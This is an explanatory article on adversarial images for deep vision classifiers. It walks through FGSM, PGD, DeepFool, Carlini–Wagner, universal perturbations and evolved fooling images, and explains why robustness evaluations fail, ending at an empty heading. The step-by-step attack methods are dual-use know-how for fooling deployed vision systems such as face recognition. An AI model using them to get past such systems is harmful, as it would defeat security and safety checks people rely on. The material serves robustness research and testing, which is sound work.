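# Which images fool deep vision models, and how far this can be predicted

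## What it means for an image to fool a vision model

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "ostrich". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which learn the task from large numbers of labelled photographs, and on several standard tests they do about as well as people. They also make mistakes that no person would make. In 2013, researchers found that a change too small to see can make a classifier label a photograph of a school bus "ostrich". Classifiers can also label patterns of stripes or coloured noise as familiar objects, and a good model can mislabel an ordinary photograph of an apple because the apple is in a mesh bag. An adversarial image is any image produced by a deliberate search for such mistakes.

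Adversarial images are easy to produce with the right tools, but predicting which objects or scenes a given model will get wrong is mostly an unsolved problem.

### From pixels to confidence

The input to a classifier is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in all. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) defines a classifier as a function from such lists to the numbers 1 to k, one for each class. In a deep network, this function is a chain of simpler ones, called layers. The last layer gives every class a score, which can be any real number, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

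A formula called the softmax turns the scores z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The probability of a class is the model's confidence in it. For a toy model with three classes, the sum looks like this:

| Class | Score | exp(score) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| toaster | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

The confidences always add up to one, so the listed classes receive all the probability even when the picture shows nothing. The confidences depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of −7, −9 and −10 would give the same result. A confidence of 0.844 therefore reflects how far "cat" outscored "dog" and "toaster", not how much the picture looks like a cat.

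The gradient of a score with respect to the image is another list of 150,528 numbers. Each entry gives the rate at which the score rises as one pixel value rises. Training already uses this kind of calculation, under the name back-propagation: it works backwards through the layers to find how each weight in the network affects the error. One more step backwards reaches the pixels. For a small change δ to an image x with gradient g,

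score(x + δ) ≈ score(x) + g·δ,

where g·δ multiplies each pixel's change by its entry in the gradient and adds up the results. Anyone who has the gradient thus knows which pixels to brighten and which to darken. The approximation gets worse as the change grows.

### Test sets and types of model

Research in this field often uses three collections of images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, some as narrow as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", and 50,000 more photographs for testing.

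Convolutional networks, such as AlexNet and ResNet-50, slide small filters across the picture. Their design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) dropped most of these assumptions. Their vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches (a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels) and processes the sequence as a language model processes words. Any patch can influence any other from the first layer, and the network has to learn from data how the patches are arranged. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet, but matched or beat them when trained on 14 to 300 million images.

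*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of two networks trained together on 400 million pairs of images and captions. One network turns images into vectors and the other turns text into vectors, and training makes the vectors of a true pair point in similar directions. To use CLIP as a classifier, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog". CLIP then measures the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and each text's vector, multiplies by a constant and applies the softmax. The best version reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training photographs. Whether an image fools CLIP depends partly on which classes the user lists and how they are worded. For example, adding "A photo of a" to the bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3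 points.

Vision-language models take an image and a text together and reply in free text, which someone must then match to a class. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured how much this matching affects the score. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, scored 43.4% when it had to pick from the 1,000 class names and any answer off the list counted as an error. It scored 52.7% when the researchers replaced such answers with the nearest class name, and 62.0% when it could describe the picture freely before the same kind of matching. The model and the photographs were the same each time, so almost 19 points of apparent error came from how the question was asked and how the answers were scored.

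### Measuring a change

Researchers usually measure how far an altered image is from its original with one of two norms. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that an attacker may change an image, as measured by one of these norms. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public ranking of more than 120 models under budgets in these two norms.

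Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually rescale this to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore allows each value to move up to eight steps up or down, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every colour value in the image can change by this much at once. If all 150,528 values in a 224×224 image change by the full 8/255, the L2 distance is 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it is only about 1.7, so an L2 budget is hard to interpret without knowing the image size.

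People can't label every altered image that an attack produces, so researchers assume that an image close enough to a labelled one has the same label. The budget sets how close it must be. Ideally, it would be as large as possible without letting the true class change. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls it a misconception that the budget is meant to keep the change invisible, and argues for measuring it in L-infinity, using a comparison of MNIST digits. Leaving out the 1s, the closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart in L2, while a noisy but clearly legible 4 was 4.8 from its original. An L2 budget large enough to allow the noise would therefore also let an attacker turn a 4 into a 9. In L-infinity, the noise measured 0.3 and the closest pair were 0.76 apart, so a budget between the two would allow the noise without letting an attacker turn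 one digit of that pair into the other. Goodfellow also described this setup as a toy game for basic research, with little relevance to practical security.

### Three families and their right answers

An image fools a model when there is a right answer and the model gets it wrong. For photographs, the right answer normally comes from people. Goodfellow treats human labels as only the best approximation to the truth, since people fall for illusions too. The source and reliability of the right answer depend on the family of image.

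A **perturbed image** is a slightly changed photograph whose correct label is taken to be that of the original. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines an adversarial example exactly. Let g be the way a person would classify an image and h the way the model does. Then x′ is an adversarial example to x if x′ lies within the budget, g puts both images in the same real class, and h agrees with g on x but not on x′. In practice hardly anyone checks the condition on g. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, state that they assume it. Their experiment shows that the assumption becomes less secure when people see an image only briefly. They altered images to mislead ten convolutional networks, with a budget of 32 steps out of 255, and showed them to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each.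 The changes influenced whether people reported, for instance, a cat or a dog, although someone with unlimited time would still have named the original class.

A **fooling image** is one that people can't recognise as anything but that a model assigns to a class with high confidence. Researchers first evolved such images by computer shortly after the discovery of perturbed ones. They need not start from a genuine image, unlike the adversarial examples that *SoK* (2024) calls "grounded". The right answer for a fooling image is 0, the extra value that the textbook's g has for nonsense. An ordinary classifier can't give that answer, so every class it picks is wrong, and its confidence is the only test. With 1,000 classes, the best the softmax allows is a probability of 0.001 for each, whereas a model that gives one class 0.99 has been fooled. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) found in *SPOOF* that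 ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 still classify nearly empty images with about that much confidence. A vision-language model, unlike an ordinary classifier, can reply that the picture shows only noise.

Some images fall between these two families. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed CIFAR-10 photographs as much as possible while keeping the model's original, correct label. At an L2 distance of 16, about nine times what a budget of 8/255 permits, the model still gave that label with confidence near 1.0, and detectors that look for low confidence caught none of the images. Borji writes that no human could label the worst of them. This claim goes further than the evidence, which consists of a pilot with five people and a second network that still labelled 48.5% of the images correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

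The last family is the **recognisable object in unusual conditions**, which can fool a model without any editing of the image. Goodfellow's apple in its mesh bag is one example. A leading model tagged it only as "material", while Goodfellow's family could tell that it was fruit, and their best guess was apple. ImageNet-A is a test set of such images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) describes it as 7,500 unedited photographs that people name correctly about 90% of the time and that ResNet-50 models consistently get wrong.

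Images in this family have no original to compare against, so judging whether one fools a model depends on its label, and the labels are poor. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked ImageNet's test photographs in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong (one "pier" is a suspension bridge), 33.3% of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Test sets derived from ImageNet have the same problem. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) cites an expert review of 676 apparent mistakes by two of the best models of 2022. In 298 cases (44%), the model was right, the image was ambiguous or the label was wrong, so researchers should check photographs that seem to fool a model before counting them.

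### What the attacker has, and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) point out in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that such an attacker can run a copy of the system at home, which makes it possible to compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access only to the model's outputs, which may be all the confidences or just the top label. Goodfellow complained that papers use "black box" for very different amounts of access, so it helps to check whether the attacker could send queries and what the model returned. An attacker who can't send queries can still build a substitute model and find an image that fools it. That image may transfer, meaning that it fools the target too.

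An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one chosen label. On ImageNet, that means an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 classes and a targeted attack with only one. Which kind matters depends on the purpose. To get through a door with face recognition, for example, an intruder has to be mistaken for someone with access, so being mistaken for a random stranger doesn't help.

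### Four kinds of prediction

"Can one predict what fools a model?" is really several questions, and the answers differ.

One can predict that some fooling input exists. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes such a claim in its title. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the products and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Suppose the total is 10 and the 150,528 weights average 0.01 in absolute value. Moving every pixel in the direction that lowers the total, by slightly more than 10/1,505 of its range, or about 1.7 steps out of 255, reverses the answer, provided no pixel hits the end of its range. The calculation applies to any photograph with that total, whatever it shows.

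Someone with white-box access to a model can use the gradient to make a good guess at which direction of change to a given image will fool the model. They may still have no idea which unaltered photographs the model gets wrong.

One can also predict whether the model will misclassify a particular image, which is a failure forecast, or which kinds of object or scene will fool it, such as buses seen from above or dogs on snow. Knowing which kinds will fool it matters most to someone deciding where a model is safe to use, and attacking a single photograph can't show this.

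A fair prediction of whether an image will fool a model must be recorded before anyone queries the model. Trying 10,000 images and keeping the one that works is a way to find a fooling image, not to predict one. Some forecasting methods use the model's own confidence, which requires a query. That makes the task easier, and their predictions must at least be recorded before anyone compares the model's answer with the label.

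The prediction must also be tested on new images, because some patterns in a model's errors are accidents of the test set. "It fails on snow" becomes a prediction once someone collects new photographs of snow. ResNet-50's failure on ImageNet-A doesn't confirm any prediction, because the set's creators kept only photographs that ResNet-50 had already misclassified.

Predictions of a model's mistakes have to be compared with a baseline. If a model gets 80% of a test set right, a forecaster who predicts "correct" for every photograph will also be right 80% of the time. Likewise, a claim that dogs on snow fool the model needs an error rate on those photographs that is higher than the model's average, and preferably higher than its error rate on dogs in general. Wrong labels can also make a forecaster look better than it is. In ImageNet, 12% of the original test labels are wrong, so a method that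 only detects mislabelled photographs will seem to predict the model's mistakes.

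## Altering a photograph by following the model's gradient

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the answer and change a photograph accordingly. When researchers first did this to deep networks in 2013, they discovered that small changes to an image could be enough to fool them. Serban and colleagues recount that others had already fooled spam filters in 2004 by editing e-mails, but those edits could be any size.

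Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f(x + r) is the model's label for the altered image, and ‖r‖₂ is the L2 size of the change. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they minimised a sum instead:

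c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the model is confident in the wrong label l, and the constant c sets how much the size of the change counts. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that uses gradients, and searched over values of c for a small change that still produced l.

Szegedy and colleagues found that this method worked on every image they tried, in every network. In the best-known case, AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The photographs were picked at random, and the average change over 64 of them was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 on the 0-to-255 scale commonly used for pixel values.

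Researchers' assumption that a model which classifies a photograph correctly will also be right about images very close to it held roughly for random changes, but not for calculated ones. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in one of the MNIST networks, while calculated changes of about 0.058 made it misread every digit. When noise made the digits hardly readable, a network still got half of them right. To explain how a network could do well on new photographs when nearly every one has a misclassified image close to it, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these misclassified images are extremely rare but lie close to every ordinary image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number.

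### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation, which also gave them a much faster attack. In a linear classifier, a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x, so the strongest change η within a budget of ε moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

η = ε·sign(w)

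With n pixel values and an average weight size of m, this raises the score by εmn. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only about εm√n when the weights are of similar size. For m = 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the shifts are:

| Input values | Shift, aligned with the weights | Typical shift, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.96 | 0.02 |
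| 150,528 (224×224 photograph) | 47 | 0.12 |

The budget is the same in both rows, but the aligned shift is 49 times as large for the larger image, assuming the average weight stays at 0.01. If weights instead shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the aligned shift still grows with √n, while the random shift stays the same.

A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave much like one near any given image, because designers choose nearly linear parts that are easy to train. The gradient can then take the place of the weights. The attack uses the gradient of the loss from training, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. A confidence of 0.844 gives a loss of 0.17, and a confidence of 0.042 gives a loss of 3.17. The fast gradient sign method raises this loss in one step:

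x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the model's weights, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the image. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the sign of its gradient.

In the paper's demonstration, GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, labelled a photograph "panda" with confidence 0.577. The attack then changed each pixel value by ε = 0.007 on GoogLeNet's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with confidence 0.993.

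The method also worked on whole test sets. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network, whose average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.976. Training the deeper network on digits with random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, as its error rate under attack was still between 86% and 91%.

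These results fit the linear explanation without proving it. The explanation assumes that the original and altered images lie on one linear piece of the network's output. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by counting the linear pieces that the output passes through as the image changes. It found significantly more in the fast gradient sign direction than in random directions, so the assumption did not hold. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) followed straight lines from 1,000 test images in each of two data sets to their altered versions, and found that the target class's score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can hold because a line with many small bends can still be nearly straight overall. Later theories offer other reasons why such changes exist.

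### Projected gradient descent

The gradient at the original photograph becomes a worse guide as the image moves away from it. With a large budget, a single step can therefore miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. In the version for an L-infinity budget, the attacker does the following:

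1. Add random noise within the budget to the photograph.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the budget, or the valid colour range, to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from the second step until the set number of steps is complete.

As a formula, with Π for the fourth step, this is

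x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α·sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)))

where L is the loss and x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image after t steps. Suppose that a red value starts at 120 with an upper limit of 128, the noise moves it to 125, and α is 2. If the gradient is positive, the value goes to 127, and then to 129, which the attacker cuts back to 128. If other pixels have meanwhile changed the image so that the gradient is now negative, the next step takes it down to 126. The fast gradient sign method can't make that correction.

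The step size has to suit the number of steps. Ten steps of 0.5 move a value by at most 5, so they can't use up a budget of 8. Very large steps make values jump back and forth between the two ends of the permitted range. Restarts repeat the search from different random noise, and the attack succeeds on a photograph if any run does. Users of the software library *Torchattacks* (2020) set the budget, the step size, the number of steps and whether to start at random. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) used a step of ε/4, 50 steps and five restarts.

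Mądry and colleagues measured what the extra work gains. They tested two networks that they had trained on PGD-altered images to make them resistant, one with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and the other with 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
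| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network with only the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by about ten points. The same method was enough to cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

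For each of a few images, the researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many altered images that were about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their losses were very similar. From this the researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD.

### The smallest change that works

PGD tests whether a change within a given size limit can alter the label the model assigns to a photograph. The other main approach, which goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It gives a distance for each photograph without requiring a limit chosen in advance.

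Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with the case that has an exact answer. If a linear classifier with two classes decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest way to the boundary is straight towards it:

r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²

The length of this change is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. If the total f(x) is 10 and each of the 150,528 weights has size 0.01, the length is about 2.6.

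For a deep network with many classes, DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current image. It estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class by dividing the gap between that class's score and the original class's score by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats the calculation until the label changes. Finally, it enlarges the total change to the image by 2% to push it across the boundary. The search usually took fewer than three rounds.

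On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's average change had an L2 size of 0.0019 times that of the photograph, compared with 0.047 for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per photograph, and the fast gradient sign method took 80. Measuring in L2 somewhat favors DeepFool, because the fast gradient sign method is designed to make a small L-infinity change, not a small L2 change. On four smaller networks, DeepFool's changes were also smaller in L-infinity, but only by a factor of about two to three. DeepFool also found slightly smaller changes than the L-BFGS search, and on one CIFAR-10 network it took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 for L-BFGS.

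DeepFool heads for whichever wrong label seems nearest. Carlini and Wagner built a slower search for a chosen label t. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·max(largest other score − score of t, −κ)

The second term falls as the score of t rises relative to the highest other score. With κ = 0, it stops falling once the two are equal, and the search then only makes the change smaller. With a larger κ, it keeps falling until t is ahead by a wider margin, which makes the model's mistake more confident. To keep the colours valid, Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel value as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over v. They also started from several random points and rounded the result to whole colour steps, repairing it if the rounding had undone the attack.

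On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when the constant c was below 0.1, and when c was above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to try 20 values of c for each image, running 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value.

In a test on 1,000 digits with random target labels, the attack succeeded every time when the second term used scores, but only 44% of the time when it used confidences. Near an ordinary image, the softmax can be so flat that the confidences hardly respond to small changes. With scores, Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image, and in one extreme case on ImageNet they needed to change only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value.

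### One change for many photographs

All these methods start a new search for each photograph. If the direction of a change matters more than the photograph it is applied to, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, one change might fool the model on many photographs.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such a change from 10,000 ImageNet training photographs. They started with a blank pattern and added it to each photograph in turn. If the model's label stayed the same, they used DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would alter it, added that to the pattern, and cut the result back to the allowed size. They repeated this over the whole set until the pattern fooled the model on enough of the photographs.

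When each pixel value could change by at most 10 steps out of 255, the finished patterns changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on which of six convolutional networks they were built for. A changed label counted even if the original label was wrong. A pattern built from only 500 photographs, fewer than the number of classes, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new photographs.

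Photographs from many classes received the same few wrong labels, called "dominant" labels, although nobody had chosen a target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Processing the photographs in a different order produced a nearly unrelated pattern that met the same requirements.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what the tester wants to know and how much computation is available:

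| Purpose | Method | Work per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Quick first check | Fast gradient sign | One gradient |
| Errors within a fixed budget | PGD | 250 gradients for 50 steps and five restarts |
| Smallest change to any wrong label | DeepFool | Usually under three rounds, with a gradient for every class in each |
| Smallest change to a chosen label | Carlini–Wagner | Up to 200,000 gradients from each starting point |
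| Same change for new photographs | Universal perturbation | None once the pattern exists |

The Carlini–Wagner figure is the full amount of computation used in the original experiments. A tester can often stop much earlier, because 1,000 steps per value of c came within 5% of the best result 92% of the time.

For serious measurements, newer variants usually do better. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks under a limit on the number of model calculations, and only a few beat the rest. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of this work, ranks σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD (Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) at the top. Cinà and colleagues also warn that the success rate at one budget may be a poor guide to the rate at others, and recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets.

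### How a search fails

If the label doesn't change, the model may be resistant, or the search for an alteration that fools it may have failed. It takes further checks to tell which.

A common fault is a poor step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, plotted the loss during PGD and found that it levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and that such small steps don't give better results either. A run of 1,000 steps may therefore be little stronger than a short one. A step size is poor if a different one raises the loss further or produces more images that fool the model. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size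 and returns to the best image so far.

A saturated softmax can stop the search. When the confidence in the correct class is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so close to 0 that the computer rounds it to 0, and the pixels don't change. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of the model's answers. Two signs of the problem are a gradient full of zeros and an attack success rate that jumps when the tester divides the scores by a constant. Croce and Hein saw both in a published CIFAR-10 model.

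The same problem had made defensive distillation look successful. This defence trains a second network on the first one's confidences, and it cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explained that distillation had made the inputs to the softmax very large. Scaling them down, with two other minor changes, brought the success rate of targeted attacks on MNIST back up to 96.4%.

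Croce and Hein's remedy is a loss that divides the gap between the top scores by another gap between scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. They compared PGD and Auto-PGD on 43 models trained to resist attack. With the cross-entropy loss, the version of PGD that was most often strongest reduced the models' average accuracy to 54.84%. Switching to the new loss lowered this to 50.47%, and switching to Auto-PGD as well lowered it to 48.53%. These results weaken the conjecture that ordinary PGD is nearly as strong as any gradient-based attack can be, and suggest that the choice of loss often matters more than the step size.

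If an attack's success rate keeps rising as the tester adds restarts, the tester had used too few. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, increasing the attack from one 40-step run to 20 runs lowered accuracy by almost three points. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that restarts are especially useful against models trained for robustness, because they let the search explore more of the permitted images.

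An attack can also be tested with a very large budget. If every pixel may change by more than half its range, an attacker can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey, and no model could tell the photographs apart. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7 of the range, so the attack in that paper must have been too weak.

An attack can also perform poorly because of the software used to run it. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how closely they matched the best result of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They traced gaps like this to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Some defences also produce misleading gradients, which require separate tests.

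### How much the subject matters

Almost any photograph can be altered to fool a model that has not been trained to resist such changes. Szegedy and colleagues succeeded with randomly chosen images, and Carlini and Wagner with every image they tested. The linear calculation suggests why the subject of the photograph matters so little. The result depends on the size of the weights, the number of pixels, the size of the change allowed and the gap between the scores, and the subject can affect only that gap.

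The size of the change needed to fool a model depends on the photograph and on the wrong label the attacker chooses. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack made an average L2 change of 1.94 for the easiest wrong digit and 6.03 for the hardest. When a network has been trained to resist such attacks, some images can't be altered to fool it within the allowed size of change. Mądry and colleagues' network still classified 45.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack. But for an ordinary model, knowing that a photograph shows a bus is little help in predicting whether an attacker can alter it successfully.

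## Evolving unrecognisable images that a model accepts with confidence

A search for an adversarial image needs neither a starting photograph nor gradients. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random noise or very simple patterns, made random changes, and kept those that raised a classifier's confidence in some class. They had hoped to get pictures that people could recognise, but they got coloured static and repeating patterns, many of which the classifier labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. They called these fooling images.

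They ran the search on two convolutional networks. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, gave the wrong top label for 42.6% of test photographs. LeNet, a much smaller network, misread 0.94% of MNIST digits.

### The MAP-Elites loop

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a collection of candidates, makes randomly altered copies of them, and keeps the copies that score better. Most such algorithms look for one best candidate. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in its general form, looks for the best candidate of every kind. An engineer could use it to find the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight. Nguyen and colleagues used it to find the image with the highest confidence for each class:

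1. Create a set of random images and get the model's confidence in every class for each of them.
2. For each class, save the image with the highest confidence as the current champion.
3. Pick a champion at random and make a randomly altered copy.
4. Show the copy to the model and read its confidence in every class.
5. Wherever the copy beats the champion of a class, save the copy as the new champion.
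6. Repeat from the third step until the budget runs out.

Suppose the champion for "lizard" has a confidence of 30% and the champion for "chain-link fence" has 12%. An altered copy of the lizard image gets 25% for "lizard" and 15% for "chain-link fence". The original stays the lizard champion, and the copy becomes the fence champion. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching. They cite a 2015 experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each class than separate searches did. Nguyen and colleagues found that searching for one class at a time also produced fooling images, but took more computation.

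### Two encodings

The encoding is the way the algorithm represents an image, and it determines what a random change does to the picture.

The direct encoding is a list of pixel values, 784 for an MNIST image. For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues used 256 by 256 pixels with three numbers each (hue, saturation and brightness), or 196,608 numbers. Every number starts at a random value and changes independently of its neighbours, so the images look like static. At first each number has a 10% chance of changing in each copy, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations.

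The indirect encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's x and y position and returns its colour. Running it at every position draws the picture. Each node applies a simple function, such as a sine or a bell curve. If brightness depends only on sin(20y), the picture has horizontal stripes, and changing the 20 to 40 doubles their number. A direct encoding would need thousands of coordinated pixel changes to double the stripes. A bell curve centred on the middle of the x-axis makes the left and right halves mirror each other. The search starts with very small CPPNs and adds nodes over time, so simple patterns come first.

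CPPNs can draw recognisable things. On the website Picbreeder, people had used them to evolve pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. When Nguyen and colleagues showed some of these pictures to AlexNet, its top label often matched the name the person had given the picture. The researchers therefore had good reason to expect their own search to produce recognisable images.

### What the search found

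LeNet was easy to fool with either encoding. Within 50 generations, every run with the direct encoding had produced images of static that LeNet labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. CPPNs took only a few generations. Some CPPN patterns recurred across separate runs. Images for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and images for "2" had a horizontal bar in the lower half.

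Nguyen and colleagues suspected that MNIST, with only 60,000 training digits, was too small to prevent this, so they tested AlexNet, trained on the much larger ImageNet. The direct encoding did much worse there. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in its images was 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, although it reached at least 99% for 45 of them. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

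AlexNet's median confidence in its top label was 86.7% on test photographs it classified correctly and 33.7% on those it got wrong. It would therefore be hard to separate the CPPN images from correctly classified photographs by rejecting low-confidence answers.

The falling rate of change may have held the direct encoding back. At the start, about 19,700 of the 196,608 numbers change in each copy. By generation 15,000, after 15 halvings, the average is below one, so many copies in the last quarter of the run would have been identical to their parents.

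The CPPN images often contained something typical of the class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. These details are easy to see once one knows the label, but that doesn't tell us whether people could guess the label from the image. Within a run, closely related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, often had nearly identical images because one champion had descended from another. A new run produced quite different images for the same classes, so knowing one pattern that fools AlexNet isn't enough to predict what the next search will find.

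Many images repeated a single motif. To find out whether the repetition mattered or was just a by-product of CPPNs, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. In many images this lowered the network's confidence slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. A network that had learned the overall structure of objects should have become less confident when a picture contained an endless grid of remote-control buttons. The researchers concluded that deep networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features instead.

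### Dogs and cats

AlexNet was harder to fool with images for the dog and cat classes, which make up about 130 of its 1,000 classes. The researchers offered two explanations, which could both be true. One was that AlexNet had learned dogs and cats more thoroughly because ImageNet has so many photographs of them. If so, larger training sets should make a model harder to fool.

The other explanation was competition between similar classes. A pattern that raises the score for one breed of dog is likely to raise the scores for other breeds too, and the softmax then splits the confidence among them. Suppose one class leads its close relatives by 5 points and all other classes are far behind. With two relatives, its confidence is 1/(1 + 2e⁻⁵), or 98.7%. With the same lead over 129 relatives, it is only 53.5%. On this explanation, having more classes makes a model harder to fool. The explanations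 could be compared by adding up the confidences of all the dog classes. If competition is the cause, the total should be high even when no single breed's confidence is high.

### Other networks and other searches

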